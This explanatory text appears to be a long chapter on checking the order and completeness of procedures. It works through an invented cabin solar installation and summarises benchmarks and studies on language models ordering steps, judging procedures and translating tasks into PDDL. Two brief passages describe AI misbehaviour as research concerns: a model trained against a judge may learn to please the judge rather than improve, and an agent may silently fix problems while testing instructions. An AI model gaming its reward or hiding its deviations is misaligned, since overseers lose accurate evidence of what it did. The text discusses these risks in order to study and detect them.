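Three of the ten pairs are inverted, so the order score is 0.7. Two of the inversions occur because the report puts the new battery's installation too early. A reader would think the new battery has already failed once, when the old one did, and might buy a generator. Moving the sentence about the installation corrects both inversions. The third, between the porch light and the inspection, doesn't affect the decision to buy a generator.

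Two tests help show whether a model can be relied on to build the timelines. The first gives it a correct account rewritten as a flashback. If it reports an ordering error, it is using the order in which events are told rather than the order in which they happened, and its other findings need checking by hand. The second swaps two events whose order clearly matters, to check whether the model reports the error. If the model sorts the same events differently on two runs, either the text is unclear or the model is unreliable, and a person has to read the passage to find out which.

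## Checking the order of steps in a procedure

The steps in a procedure are in the right order if everything each step needs is in place before the reader reaches it. More than one order can usually meet that condition. Someone fitting a new door can buy the paint and the handle in either order, but has to buy both before finishing the job. The order of events in an account can be checked against what happened, but instructions can't be checked that way, because the reader may be the first person to carry them out.

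### What steps need and what they change

A precondition is something that must be true before someone can carry out a step properly, and an effect is something the step changes. An order constraint requires one step to be finished before another begins. Most constraints arise because one step's effect is another step's precondition. *CaT-BENCH* (Lal, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a shortcake recipe in which the cook can move the cakes to a cooling rack only after baking them.

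Order also matters when one step builds on or modifies the effect of another. For example, someone can varnish a table and then paint it, but the varnish won't protect the paint.

The constraints usually form a partial order, so some steps can be done in either order. The cook can beat the cream for the shortcake filling before or after making the dough, because neither step depends on the other.

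To test a list of steps, a checker needs to know each step's predecessors, the steps that someone must finish before starting it. *RegulAR* (2026), an augmented-reality assistant for practical tasks, stores them as a set, $\operatorname{Pred}(s)$, for each step $s$. A list is in a valid order if:

$$\operatorname{Pred}(s) \subseteq \{\text{steps listed before } s\} \quad \text{for every step } s$$

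A program can go through the list in order, record each finished step, and stop at any step with a predecessor missing from the record. It then reports which step comes too early and which predecessors are missing.

### Installing the cabin's solar system

Suppose the invented cabin report also contains instructions for installing the equipment:

- **S1:** Mount the charge controller, the device that regulates how the panel charges the battery.
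- **S2:** Put the refrigerator in place.
- **S3:** Connect the battery to the controller.
- **S4:** Check that the controller shows the battery voltage.
- **S5:** Connect the solar panel.
- **S6:** Connect the refrigerator.

Suppose also that the controller's manual, which is invented too, requires the owner to connect the battery and check the voltage before connecting the panel, and to connect appliances last. The constraints are then:

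$$S1 \rightarrow S3 \rightarrow S4 \rightarrow S5 \rightarrow S6 \qquad \text{and} \qquad S2 \rightarrow S6$$

The owner can put the refrigerator in place (S2) at any time before S6, but the other five steps have only one possible order. That gives S2 five possible positions, so five of the 720 possible orders are valid.

The program rejects the order 1-2-5-3-4-6. It accepts S1 and S2 but stops at S5 because the owner hasn't yet done S4. Anyone following this list would connect the panel to a controller with no battery. The order 1-3-4-5-2-6 passes because it only delays moving the refrigerator.

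Many scores would nevertheless favor the faulty list, because they compare it with a single reference order instead of with the constraints. With S1 to S6 as the reference, the two lists score as follows:

| | 1-2-5-3-4-6 (faulty) | 1-3-4-5-2-6 (valid) |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the reference exactly | No | No |
| Steps in the same position as in the reference | 3 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Pairs of steps in the same order as in the reference | 13 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
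| Most steps that keep their reference order | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Constrained pairs in the right order | 9 of 11 | 11 of 11 |

The faulty list has two inversions and the valid one has three, but the valid list's inversions all pair S2 with steps that don't depend on it. Only 11 of the 15 pairs of steps are constrained, directly or through other steps. Counting inversions only among those pairs ranks the lists correctly. Even then, an average is a poor basis for accepting a procedure, and a list of the broken constraints is more useful, because one broken constraint can be enough to ruin the procedure.

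Anika and Miah (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs' Reasoning Over Ordered Procedural Steps*, tried to avoid the problem by testing models only on recipes with a strict order. They started with 5,000 recipes of six to eight steps and had a language model filter out those with interchangeable steps, which left 1,740. Even so, in their example recipe, an apple cheese casserole, the cook can put the apples in the dish before or after making the batter.

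Qwen3 8B, the best of the five small models tested, put about 96% of the pairs of steps in the reference order but only 71% of the steps in the right position. Moving a step near the start of a list shifts the steps after it, so a position score can make a small difference look large.

An order can also satisfy every constraint and fail because a step undoes something that a later step needs. Suppose the report included a step after S4 to disconnect the battery to tidy the cables, but no step to reconnect it. S3 and S4 would still come before S5, but the battery would be disconnected from the controller when the owner connected the panel. To catch this, the checker has to record the state of the equipment after each step, such as what is mounted and connected, and compare it with the next step's preconditions.

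### Asking about pairs of steps

Someone who knows solar equipment could write down the constraints for six steps in a few minutes. For a longer or less familiar procedure, a checker might ask a language model, for every pair of steps, whether one must come before the other.

Lal and colleagues tested this on 57 recipes for which people had already drawn dependency graphs. They asked 2,840 yes-or-no questions of the form "Must step 8 happen before step 10?" or "Must step 10 happen after step 8?" The steps depended on each other in half of the questions. The table gives some of the results, with F1 averaged over dependent and independent pairs. Guessing would score about 0.5.

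| Model and what it had to give | F1 | Dependent pairs recognized | Independent pairs recognized |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, answer only | 0.49 | 92% | 19% |
| GPT-4o, answer and explanation | 0.70 | 86% | 57% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answer only | 0.60 | 76% | 46% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answer and explanation | 0.68 | 97% | 44% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, answer and explanation | 0.73 | 93% | 54% |

Most of the models predicted too many dependencies. When GPT-4o answered without an explanation, it labeled 81% of the independent pairs of steps as dependent. A later model, o1-preview, which generates reasoning before it answers, scored 0.80 but still had a slight bias toward predicting dependencies.

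Lal and colleagues suspected that the models were relying on the order in which the recipe listed the steps, so they swapped two independent steps and asked the same question again. The correct answer was still "no", but GPT-4o gave the same answer both times in only 48% of cases, or 58% when it also had to explain its answer. Even the most consistent of the original nine models also gave contradictory answers on at least a fifth of the pairs when "before" became "after".

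These models are now old, so we can infer little about current ones from the exact figures. The bias is still worth testing for, because a checker that infers constraints from the listed order will approve any order it is given.

In the cabin example, if the checker wrongly required S2 to come before S3, it would reject three of the five valid orders. Leaving out the constraint between S4 and S5 would be worse, because the checker would then accept 40 orders, 35 of them faulty. One faulty order is 1-2-5-3-4-6, which connects the panel before the battery.

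Lal and colleagues also examined 50 of GPT-4o's wrong answers. In 40% of them, the model had missed an indirect dependency, one that runs through an intermediate step. For example, it answered that moving the shortcakes to the rack didn't depend on mixing the flour, though the cook has to mix the flour before baking them. A checker can avoid many of these errors by prompting the model only for direct dependencies and using a program to work out the indirect ones.

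The model should also name the precondition that creates each constraint. "S5 needs S4" is hard to verify, but "the manual requires a voltage reading before anyone connects the panel" is a claim someone can look up. It helps to ask about each pair in both directions, with the steps listed in a random order, and mark the pair as unresolved if the answers disagree.

*ISO-Bench* (2025), which shows models a picture of one step and a description of others, found that most models were slightly better at judging what must come after a step than what must come before it. Questions about what comes before usually require knowledge of preconditions, which instructions often leave unstated.

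### Building a graph of the whole task

Another approach is to produce a task graph, with an arrow from each step to the steps that have to wait for it. In *TaskLAMA* (Yuan, Kazemi and colleagues, 2023), any order that follows the arrows counts as correct. The paper's graph for making mayonnaise has nine steps, four of which can come in any order.

Annotators wrote steps for 1,612 tasks, such as installing a light switch or planning a wedding in Italy, and drew graphs of how the steps depended on each other. They needed three rounds of training. Early on, some drew a single line of steps instead of a graph, the same mistake a model makes when it treats every step as depending on the one before.

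The language model in the study was good at listing the steps of a task in a sensible order. But when it had to say whether one step should come before another, it was right only 47.5% of the time after seeing a few examples, and 49.6% when the examples included reasoning. Always answering "no dependency" would have scored 53.8%. Tuning the model's prompt on the training data raised its accuracy to 78.6%.

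A model can write steps in a workable order without being able to reliably identify which parts of that order matter. One explanation is that many recipes and guides give steps in a conventional order, which a model can reproduce without learning which steps are interchangeable. In the tests on generated steps, keeping the model's original order worked about as well as any method of predicting the dependencies.

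Predicting each dependency separately can also produce a cycle. The model may predict that A must precede B, B must precede C, and C must precede A, which leaves no valid order. Yuan and colleagues resolve a cycle by deleting the dependencies in it and treating its steps as unordered relative to each other. This produces a usable graph, but it is risky for a checker because it can delete correct dependencies along with the wrong one. Suppose a model correctly predicts that S3 comes before S4 and S4 before S5, then wrongly adds that S5 comes before S3, perhaps because the controller seems to need power from the panel. Deleting all three constraints would let the faulty order 1-2-5-3-4-6 pass.

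A cycle shows that at least one of the constraints is wrong, but the others may be correct. It is safer to look up the reason for each constraint and delete only those that have none. Sometimes the cycle is in the instructions themselves. If a guide says to activate an account with a code from the app, and to open the app by logging in to the activated account, nobody can follow it. A program that deletes cycles automatically would hide this error.

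### Extracting the graph from a document

When a manual or an official procedure exists, a program can try to extract the constraints from it. The graph may then need more than arrows, because many documents contain choices. Du, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *PAGED*, use the example of a restaurant. A customer may order food, drinks or both, then pays either by card or in cash, while the restaurant prepares the meal and the tableware at the same time. They represent each of these with a gateway, a point where the procedure splits:

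- An inclusive gateway allows one or more branches, as with food and drinks.
- An exclusive gateway allows exactly one, as with card and cash.
- A parallel gateway requires all the branches but lets them run side by side, as with the meal and the tableware.

If a program reads the parallel gateway as a sequence with cooking first, it will wrongly reject a procedure in which the restaurant lays the table before cooking. If it reads the gateway as an exclusive choice, it will wrongly accept a procedure that leaves out cooking.

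The benchmark has 3,394 pairs of documents and graphs. Du and colleagues generated each document from an existing graph of a business process, partly with ChatGPT. Language models extracted the actions from these documents fairly well but rarely reached an F1 of 0.5 on the gateways and arrows. Documents by human experts may be harder still, since they weren't written from a graph.

Du and colleagues improved the results by having a second program check the gateways. One of its rules is that two actions on the same object can't happen in parallel, so someone has to create a profile before sending it. Another is that neighboring actions on different objects can probably happen in parallel, as with the meal and the tableware.

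These rules are only rough guides. Signing a form and dating it involve the same object, but the order doesn't matter. In the cabin example, the battery and the solar panel are different objects, yet the order in which the owner connects them is the most important constraint. That constraint comes from how the controller works and can't be inferred from the names of the objects.

*Multi-Agent Procedural Graph Extraction with Structural and Logical Refinement* (Ying, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a later system tested on the same benchmark. Its simulator looks for faults by following the graph from start to end many times, for example 10,000, choosing branches at random. It reports problems such as dead ends, and a language model suggests repairs. Another model describes each gateway in words and compares the description with the original document. The system then repeats the extraction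 with the most important corrections.

Ying and colleagues report substantial improvements in the structure and logic of the graphs. But a simulated run can show only that a graph is internally consistent. If the graph has the owner connect the panel before the battery, the simulator will still reach the end, because it contains no information about controllers. Comparing the graph with the document would reveal the mistake only if the document has the right order.

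That limitation is serious when the document is the text under review. A graph extracted from the cabin instructions would contain whatever order they gave, so checking the instructions against it would not show whether that order was right. The constraints have to come from somewhere else, such as the manufacturer's manual or someone who has done the job. Extracting a graph from the text under review can still help find contradictions within it, such as a note at the end of a recipe that says to start by soaking the beans overnight.

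A person can also correct the graph before anyone relies on it. *PADME* (2025) converts written procedures into graphs for AI agents to carry out. It lets experts edit the steps and arrows, on the grounds that errors are easier to see in a drawing than in prose. In the cabin example, a person would check five arrows.

### How well models order and check steps

*STEPBENCH* (Rahmani, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents the largest recent test, a benchmark of 6,885 procedures from wikiHow, a website of practical guides. The procedures have a median of four steps and cover 81 categories, from computing to garden pests. GPT-4.1 selected the procedures, removed steps it classified as unnecessary, and rearranged the rest where it classified the order as wrong.

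Each procedure provides material for four tests with known answers:

1. **Last step:** The model sees every step except the last and chooses the missing one from four candidates.
2. **Missing step:** The gap can be anywhere in the procedure, and the model again has four candidates.
3. **Incorrect step:** A step from another procedure in the same category replaces one of the original steps, and the model has to find it.
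4. **Whole order:** The model receives all the steps shuffled and has to restore the reference order.

For the first two tests, the wrong candidates include one that closely resembles the missing step and one that fits the general topic. The benchmark also has models write their own steps, but scoring them requires a judge that can recognize different valid procedures.

These are the shares of correct answers for five of the 12 models:

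| Model | Last step | Missing step | Incorrect step | Whole order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 75.7% | 73.6% | 66.5% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78.8% | 78.2% | 71.1% | 58.7% |
| Command A | 65.5% | 59.1% | 61.2% | 44.3% |
| Qwen3 14B | 53.9% | 24.9% | 56.9% | 45.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.6% | 26.3% | 48.0% | 16.0% |

Rahmani and colleagues conclude that ordering is the hardest of these tasks. The percentages don't quite establish that, because some of the tests are easier to pass by guessing. A model that guesses will pick the right candidate out of four 25% of the time, but will put four steps in the reference order only about 4% of the time, since there are 24 possible orders. The results do show that the abilities are distinct. Command A and Qwen3 14B were almost equal at ordering, but Command A was more than twice as good at finding a missing step.

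The test with an incorrect step is the closest of the four to fact-checking, and even the best model missed nearly three in ten of the substituted steps. The model also had the information that exactly one step was wrong, which a checker lacks. The test therefore doesn't show how often a model would flag an error in a correct procedure.

Longer procedures made the substitutes easier for some models to find and harder for others. Gemini 3 Flash found 68.5% of them in procedures with four steps and 80.3% in those with nine or more, perhaps because the extra steps help show what the procedure is about. Qwen3 4B, a much smaller model, found 51.1% in procedures with three steps but 42.5% in those with seven or eight.

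A step substituted from another procedure is also different from a correct step in the wrong place. *Inductive Bias Extraction and Matching for LLM Prompts* (2025) uses misplaced steps as wrong answers in a multiple-choice test and describes them as especially hard to reject because they bring the reader closer to the goal. "Connect the solar panel" looks reasonable as the third step in the cabin instructions because the owner has to connect it at some point.

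### What an exact match leaves unknown

GPT-5.6 Sol's 63.0% is an average over procedures of very different lengths. The model restored the reference order for 86.8% of the procedures with two steps but only 33.1% of those with nine or more. Its orders for the long procedures were still usually close. On a scale of partial agreement where 100 is a perfect match, its score fell only from 86.8 to 76.6.

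Much of the drop may come from longer procedures having more places where the model's order can differ from the reference. A procedure with nine steps has eight neighboring pairs. If the model matched the reference on each pair 86.8% of the time, independently, it would match all eight about 32% of the time, which is close to the measured 33.1%. This comparison is rough, but it means the drop isn't good evidence that models order each pair less accurately in long procedures.

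It also isn't clear how many of the differences are errors. Rahmani and colleagues warn that a different order can still be valid when some steps are interchangeable, and that their scores don't identify which dependency, if any, an order breaks. The cabin instructions, for example, have five valid orders, so someone who understood every constraint and picked one of those orders at random would match the reference only 20% of the time. Long procedures probably have more interchangeable steps, so the scores for them may understate the models' ability the most.

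The reference orders aren't all reliable either. Three people compared 200 of the edited procedures with the originals, and at least two of them judged 81.5% of the edits correct. Some of the other edits may have dropped a necessary step rather than put steps in the wrong order, but a model could still lose credit for a correct answer or gain credit for matching a faulty reference.

At one setting, the scoring program for the ordering test counted 440 of Gemini 3 Flash's answers as wrong because it couldn't read their format. Leaving them out would raise the model's score from 58.7% to about 62.7%, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's, though the unreadable answers may have been to harder questions.

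The models may also have seen some of the wikiHow articles in training and remembered the order. The team therefore repeated the tests on 214 procedures from articles created in 2026. After adjustments for category and length, average scores on the first three tests changed by at most 1.4 points, but ordering scores fell by 8.3 points on average, and fell for every model. Memory could explain the drop, but the new set is small and differs in other ways, such as shorter descriptions of the goal.

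So the true rate of ordering errors could be well below 37%, and the benchmark can't show how far below. Procedures with two steps would be the easiest to check, because each has only one alternative order. GPT-5.6 Sol reversed the reference order, or gave no usable answer, in 13.2% of them. A person could usually see at once whether the two steps would still work in reverse. For longer procedures, someone would have to write down the constraints and test the model's order against them.

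The same uncertainty arises when someone checks instructions by having a model order the steps and comparing the result with the text. If the two orders differ, the checker still has to find a precondition that one of them breaks. If they agree, the model may only have repeated a common mistake, so steps that could cause damage or injury are still worth checking against the manual.

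## Judging whether a procedure would reach its goal

A procedure whose steps are in a valid order can still fail because a step is missing, too vague to follow, or harmful. If the invented cabin instructions left out S6 (connect the refrigerator), the other five steps would still be in a valid order, but the refrigerator would never run.

There are three main ways to judge a whole procedure. A model can compare it with a trusted reference, a program can run its steps in a formal model of the task, or someone can carry it out. Carrying it out usually gives the best evidence, but it tends to require the most resources and may cause the damage the check was meant to prevent.

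### Comparing a procedure with a reference

*How2Everything* (Chang, Lo and colleagues, 2026) applies the first method to everyday instructions. Its protocol, How2Score, uses a language model to look for critical failures, which are faults that stop a procedure from reaching its goal or make it impossible to follow. A critical failure can be an omission, an extra action, a contradiction, severe vagueness or some other departure from the reference. Harmless differences, such as a different message on a pot meant as a gift, don't count.

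One example is selling a share of a jointly owned apartment. In the reference procedure, the seller notifies the co-owners through a notary, waits 30 days in case any of them wants to buy the share, and only then sells it to someone else. A model's version included the notary, the letter and the postal receipt, but left out the 30-day wait. Each of its steps looks reasonable alone, so finding the omission requires checking what the whole procedure needs.

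Vagueness can be just as serious. A recipe for glazed nuts in a slow cooker failed because it didn't give the cooking times or say when to take the lid off.

How2Bench contains 7,000 procedures, 500 from each of 14 topics, taken from about 351,000 that GPT-4.1 extracted from 980,000 web pages. The model being tested receives the goal, the resources that the reference procedure uses and the number of steps, then writes the procedure. Listing the resources makes the model less likely to choose a different method, which would be harder to score.

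Three people also marked the critical failures in 200 generated procedures. In early trials, some annotators treated every difference from the reference as critical, while others overlooked obvious failures in text that read well. Their agreement was 0.27 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Better training and a qualification test raised it to 0.59 on whether a procedure contained any failure, but agreement on where the first failure occurred was 0.31. A checker should therefore expect more disagreement about where a fault is than about whether there is one.

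GPT-5 agreed with the majority of the annotators on 83.0% of the procedures. How2Judge, an 8-billion-parameter model that the team trained to imitate GPT-5's verdicts, agreed on 80.5%. Individual annotators agreed with the majority of the others on 84.7% to 88.5%, so both models were nearly as reliable as a single annotator. But the team had left out procedures that required specialist knowledge, so the figures don't show how well a model would judge electrical work, for example.

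The main advantage of this method is its price. Scoring all 7,000 procedures with GPT-5 costs about $15, or a fifth of a cent each. The human labels cost $18 per procedure.

### Whether a better score means better instructions

Chang and colleagues also used the score as a reward in training. The share of procedures without a critical failure rose by 10 to 13 percentage points in three models. In the smallest model, it rose from 30.3% to 43.5%.

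A model trained this way may learn to please the judge instead of writing better instructions, so the team tested several other explanations for the gains:

- **Length:** Without a reward for staying close to the reference's length, the models wrote procedures up to 53% longer than the references and made large gains that probably came from the extra length. The reported gains come from training that included this reward.
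- **The judge's habits:** The gains persisted when GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the same procedures. GPT-5's agreement is weak evidence, because How2Judge learned from its verdicts, but Gemini's is more independent.
- **Format:** If the models had mainly learned the expected layout, a model that was early in its general training should have gained about as much as a fully trained one. Instead, the gain grew from 3.6 points at 10% of that training to 20.3 points at the end.
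- **Memorization:** The team showed two models the source web pages up to ten times. The models became much better at predicting the text of those pages, but their scores rose by at most 3.3 and 6.1 points.

These results make it likely that the models learned to avoid the failures that the judges look for. Nobody carried out the instructions, so the results don't show whether more people would succeed with them. Chang and colleagues warn that the score can't replace expert review or execution where safety is at stake.

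### What a pass rate says about one procedure

Rahmani and colleagues, whose benchmark also tests the ordering of steps, use the same definition of a critical failure to score complete procedures. Their judge, StepEval, is another small model that imitates GPT-5. It found no critical failure in 92.1% of the procedures by GPT-5.6 Sol. They call this percentage the valid-plan rate.

StepEval agreed with the human majority on 82.5% of 200 test procedures, so it was wrong about one in six by that standard. It rejected 80.2% of those that people had marked as failing and passed 84.8% of those that people had accepted. At those rates, it would pass only about 85% of a set of perfect procedures. If $v$ is the true share of sound procedures, the reported figure would require:

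$$0.848\,v + 0.198\,(1-v) = 0.921 \quad\Rightarrow\quad v \approx 1.11$$

A share above 100% is impossible, so the error rates from the human test can't be right for GPT-5.6 Sol's procedures. Chance may explain part of the mismatch, since the 84.8% comes from only about 100 procedures and could easily be off by seven points. The judge's error rates may also be different for text by a strong model. The 92.1% is too high if fluent writing leads the judge to accept more flawed procedures, but it may be about right if a strong model's good procedures are easier to recognize. People would have to check a sample of that model's procedures to find out.

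Even with known error rates, the meaning of a single verdict depends on how often the writer is right. The table applies StepEval's rates from the human test to 100 procedures from each of two imaginary writers:

| | 80 of 100 are sound | 95 of 100 are sound |
|---|---|---|
| Sound procedures that pass | 68 | 81 |
| Sound procedures that the judge rejects | 12 | 14 |
| Faulty procedures that pass | 4 | 1 |
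| Faulty procedures that the judge rejects | 16 | 4 |
| Rejections that are correct | 57% | 22% |

With the better writer, almost four in five rejections are false alarms. With the weaker writer, about one in 18 procedures that pass is faulty, which may be acceptable for recipes but not for wiring. The judge is much more useful for comparing writers or for choosing which of a thousand procedures a person should read first.

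The reference can also be wrong, as the human check of Rahmani and colleagues' references showed. If a reference omits a necessary step, the judge may pass a procedure that also omits it, or treat the step as unnecessary in a better procedure that includes it. GPT-4.1 accepted 96.6% of the references in How2Bench, but the same model had also extracted and filtered them.

The opposite problem is rejecting a valid alternative. StepEval can accept small variations. For instance, it accepted a Linux command that showed how long a computer had been running, although the reference used an option that formats the output differently. A completely different method is harder to judge. The cabin's owner could buy a power station with a built-in battery and controller. Instructions for using it would have no counterpart to S1 or S3, so a judge that looks for those steps might reject the instructions.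 To reduce this risk, the checker can ask the judge what each missing step achieves and whether the procedure achieves it another way.

Scores may also depend on how familiar the tasks are. The average valid-plan rate was 16.2 points lower on procedures from wikiHow articles created in 2026, after adjusting for category and length. Chang and colleagues' experiment suggests that memorizing the source pages adds only a few points, so the newer procedures may be harder to write or judge for other reasons.

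### Running the steps in a formal model

A second approach replaces the reference with an explicit description of how the task works, usually written in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. As *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) explains, a task in PDDL consists of two files. The domain file defines the possible actions, with the preconditions and effects of each. The problem file lists the objects, the goal and the facts that are true at the start.

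A program called a validator then goes through the procedure one action at a time. Let $s_0$ be the set of facts true at the start, $a_1, \dots, a_n$ the actions and $G$ the goal. Each action has preconditions, facts that it adds and facts that it deletes. The procedure is valid if, for every $i$ from 1 to $n$,

$$\text{pre}(a_i) \subseteq s_{i-1}, \qquad s_i = \big(s_{i-1} \setminus \text{del}(a_i)\big) \cup \text{add}(a_i)$$

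and if $G \subseteq s_n$ at the end. In words, every action must be possible when its turn comes, and the goal must be true after the last one.

For the invented cabin instructions, the domain file could contain:

| Action | Preconditions | Facts it adds |
|---|---|---|
| S1: Mount the controller | None | Controller mounted |
| S2: Put the refrigerator in place | None | Refrigerator in place |
| S3: Connect the battery | Controller mounted | Battery connected |
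| S4: Check the voltage | Battery connected | Voltage confirmed |
| S5: Connect the panel | Battery connected, voltage confirmed | Panel connected |
| S6: Connect the refrigerator | Panel connected, refrigerator in place | Refrigerator connected |

The goal is "Refrigerator connected". If the instructions omit S4, the validator stops at S5. If they omit S6, every remaining step works, but the goal isn't true at the end. The validator also detects a step that disconnects the battery between S4 and S5, because that step deletes "Battery connected", which S5 needs.

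VAL is a common validator for PDDL. Researchers also use formal tasks to test language models. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Marquez and colleagues, 2022) draws on the kinds of tasks used in the International Planning Competition. According to Rahmani and colleagues, ACPBench generates questions such as whether an action is possible or a plan is valid. A program can check the answers because the formal model defines what is true. For instructions about a real cabin, someone first has to translate the task into PDDL, and a mistake in the translation can make the validator accept a bad procedure.

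### Where translation goes wrong

Syntax errors are the least dangerous because the program reports them. The worst errors produce a formal task that runs but differs from the task in the text. *Planetarium* (2024) found that 94.4% of GPT-4o's translations looked valid, but only 24.8% were correct.

Models have improved since then. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (2026) reports that current models routinely translate goals for testing video games correctly, though subtle errors remain. But validity and correctness can still differ a good deal. Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, accept a translation only if it passes five checks:

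1. The file has no syntax errors.
2. It uses the domain's terms correctly.
3. A planning program can find a solution.
4. VAL accepts that solution.
5. A language model finds no mismatch with the original description.

Many accepted translations still didn't match the reference version, even in runs with GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. Some of the differences may be harmless, since one task can have several correct encodings. The mismatch was worse in PDDL 2.1, an extension for time and quantities. This matters for a procedure like the apartment sale, where the missing step is a 30-day wait.

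Three kinds of error would make the validator too lenient in the cabin example. If the initial state wrongly lists the battery as connected, instructions without S3 will pass. If the goal is only "Panel connected", instructions without S6 will pass. If the translator omits S5's requirement for a voltage check, instructions without S4 will pass.

Forgotten preconditions are hard to prevent because the source text often leaves them unstated. *PDDLCoder* (Laule, Hauswirth et al., 2026) gives the example of a robot that moves colored rings between pegs. Models often produced plans in which the robot moved a ring from underneath another one, which the description had not ruled out. The paper's system therefore has a model check the finished plan against the original description, without seeing the PDDL code, and this check can detect that the ring is stuck.

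When run in a separate simulation with the correct rules, PDDLCoder's plans worked for 89.6% of 106 problems. The paper's adaptations of earlier translation systems reached at most 45.3%, while models that wrote plans directly reached 74.5%. So using a poor formal model can produce fewer working plans than using none.

Repeated repair helps only when something triggers it. According to *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (2025), revision fixed most syntax errors and cases where the program found no plan, but had no effect on wrong plans, because these produced no error message. Having a model look for such mistakes may not help either. In *Text2World* (2025), a model checking PDDL for errors of meaning was right 55% of the time, barely better than chance, though newer models may do better.

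The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) calls the problem circular, since proving a formal description correct requires another correct description to compare it with. A checker can still test the description by giving the validator procedures that should fail. For the cabin, these could include a version without S6 and one that connects the panel before the battery. If either passes, the description is missing something. As with order constraints, the preconditions should come from the manual rather than from the procedure under review.

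The validator will always miss whatever the description leaves out. For example, "battery connected" becomes true whether the owner uses a proper cable or a dangerously thin one. Running the validator takes almost no effort, so nearly all the work is in writing and checking the description. That work is easier to justify when many procedures involve the same equipment.

### Carrying out software instructions

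Software instructions are the easiest to test by running them, because a failed attempt usually does no lasting harm. The test should run in a container, an isolated environment with only the programs someone has installed there. *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs* (2026) recommends containers because each test starts from a clean system and leaves nothing behind. On the writer's computer, instructions may work only because it already has a program the writer forgot to mention.

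In *The State of Open Science in Software Engineering Research*, Muttakin, Mondal and Roy (2026) show how often human-written instructions fail. They followed the documentation for 100 packages of code and data that accompanied research papers, using isolated environments. Only 40 packages ran completely, 13 of them without changes. The work took about 650 hours, or 6.5 hours per package.

Of the 60 packages that failed or ran only in part, 42 had inadequate documentation. The steps were unclear or out of logical order in 24 of these, and key steps were missing in 19. In one case, a command lacked the option that gives the program access to the graphics processor. The program reported a division by zero, and finding the real cause took five hours. A test can therefore stop at a different step from the one that is faulty.

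A procedure can run to the end without reaching its goal. Of the 40 packages that ran completely, only 14 reproduced the results in the original papers. A checker should therefore decide what counts as success before starting. *SetupX* (2026), which studies agents that install software, treats a setup as working only if the target programs run in it without setup failures.

Running a procedure once often reveals only the first fault. In *Containing the Reproducibility Gap* (2026), containers resolved the installation errors in 64 of 96 code repositories, which exposed later faults such as missing data files. The checker has to fix each fault and run the procedure again from a clean environment.

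An AI agent can do much of this work, but it may also fix problems as it goes. The agent in *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs* reads error messages and issues new commands to install what is missing. This helps get software running, but it works as a test of the instructions only if the agent records every departure from them, since a reader without its skills would have been stuck at the first one.

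Some software teams test their instructions by running them automatically. Writers interviewed for *A Second Set of Eyes* (2026) use tools that carry out documented procedures before publication. The developers of Octopus, a physics program, are converting about 50 tutorials so that a test system can run each one in a fresh environment, according to *Extending the reach of real-space real-time TDDFT* (2026). The computing required can limit such tests. *A differentiable software suite for accelerated simulation of turbulent flows* (2026) describes 15 example scripts, only some of which run whenever the documentation changes.

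A program that runs commands can't test whether people will understand the text around them. Testing that requires watching people try. In *From Guidelines to Practice* (2026), 72.2% of attempts to use research software succeeded in the basic condition, 84.2% with improved documentation, and 90% when people also had a ready-made environment, but the differences weren't statistically significant. The last group fell short of 100% because one method ran out of memory, so a failed trial doesn't always mean the instructions are wrong.

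### Simulating physical steps

Simulation can catch many faults in a procedure before anyone runs it on expensive equipment. Hsu, Setty and colleagues (2026) tested this in *PRISM* with PCR, a routine laboratory technique for copying DNA. Six language models translated written steps into commands for laboratory robots, and the team ran those commands in a virtual copy of the laboratory.

Five of the six models left out the step of opening machines before having a robot arm put a plate inside. The simulation detected the resulting collisions and returned a description of each problem. Some models then fixed every instance of the mistake, while others fixed only the one described in the message and failed again at the next machine.

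One procedure passed all the simulated checks but never removed the plate's seal, which had to come off for a correct reading. The simulation covered the movements of objects, not liquids, chemistry or biology, so a researcher had to find the omission. Without the simulation, a model reviewing its own procedure resolved a conflict between two plates but then marked the procedure as ready even though its steps still put plates into closed machines.

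Finally, the team ran a generated procedure on real robots. The test samples gave a strong signal, the control samples didn't, and the readings were consistent with those a scientist got by hand.

Other laboratory work also shows why procedures need to be tested in practice. In *A Self-Evolving Agentic System for Automated Generation and Execution of Biological Protocols* (2026), generated workflows passed 96.6% of the software checks, but some failures in a later experiment appeared only when the procedure was run in the laboratory, and the system had to revise it before it worked.

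Even in a real trial, a flawed procedure can succeed. The cabin's owner could skip the voltage check in S4 and have no trouble, because the check matters only when something is wrong with the battery or its connection. An apartment sale without the 30-day wait might seem to go through until a co-owner objects. Repeating the trial helps, but a procedure that fails a quarter of the time still has a 6% chance of succeeding ten times in a row.

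### Choosing by the cost of failure

Here is how the methods would probably deal with four invented faults in the cabin instructions:

| Fault | Judge with a reference | Validator | Real trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| S6 is missing | Likely to find it | Finds it | Finds it |
| S4 is missing | Likely to find it if the reference includes S4 | Finds it if S5 requires the check | Finds it only if the voltage is wrong |
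| The text says "use a suitable cable" without giving a thickness | May find it | Misses it | Finds it if someone picks the wrong cable |
| The manual itself gives the wrong order | Misses it if the reference comes from the manual | Misses it if the model comes from the manual | May find it by damaging the controller |

Which method to use depends mainly on how much a failure would cost and whether someone could undo it:

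- **Cheap and reversible:** Carry out the procedure. Installing a program in a container is often quicker than any analysis of the instructions, and a model judge can help choose what to try first.
- **Cheap but irreversible:** Try it on a small sample, such as varnish on a scrap of wood.
- **Costly but reversible:** Rehearse on a copy and keep a way back. The agent in SetupX, for example, saves a snapshot before trying a fix. The checker should test that the backup works before relying on it, and remember that restoring a computer won't recall an email it has sent.
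- **Costly and irreversible:** Have an expert compare the steps with an authoritative source, and use a validator or simulation if a good one exists. A pass from a model judge isn't enough at the error rates measured so far.

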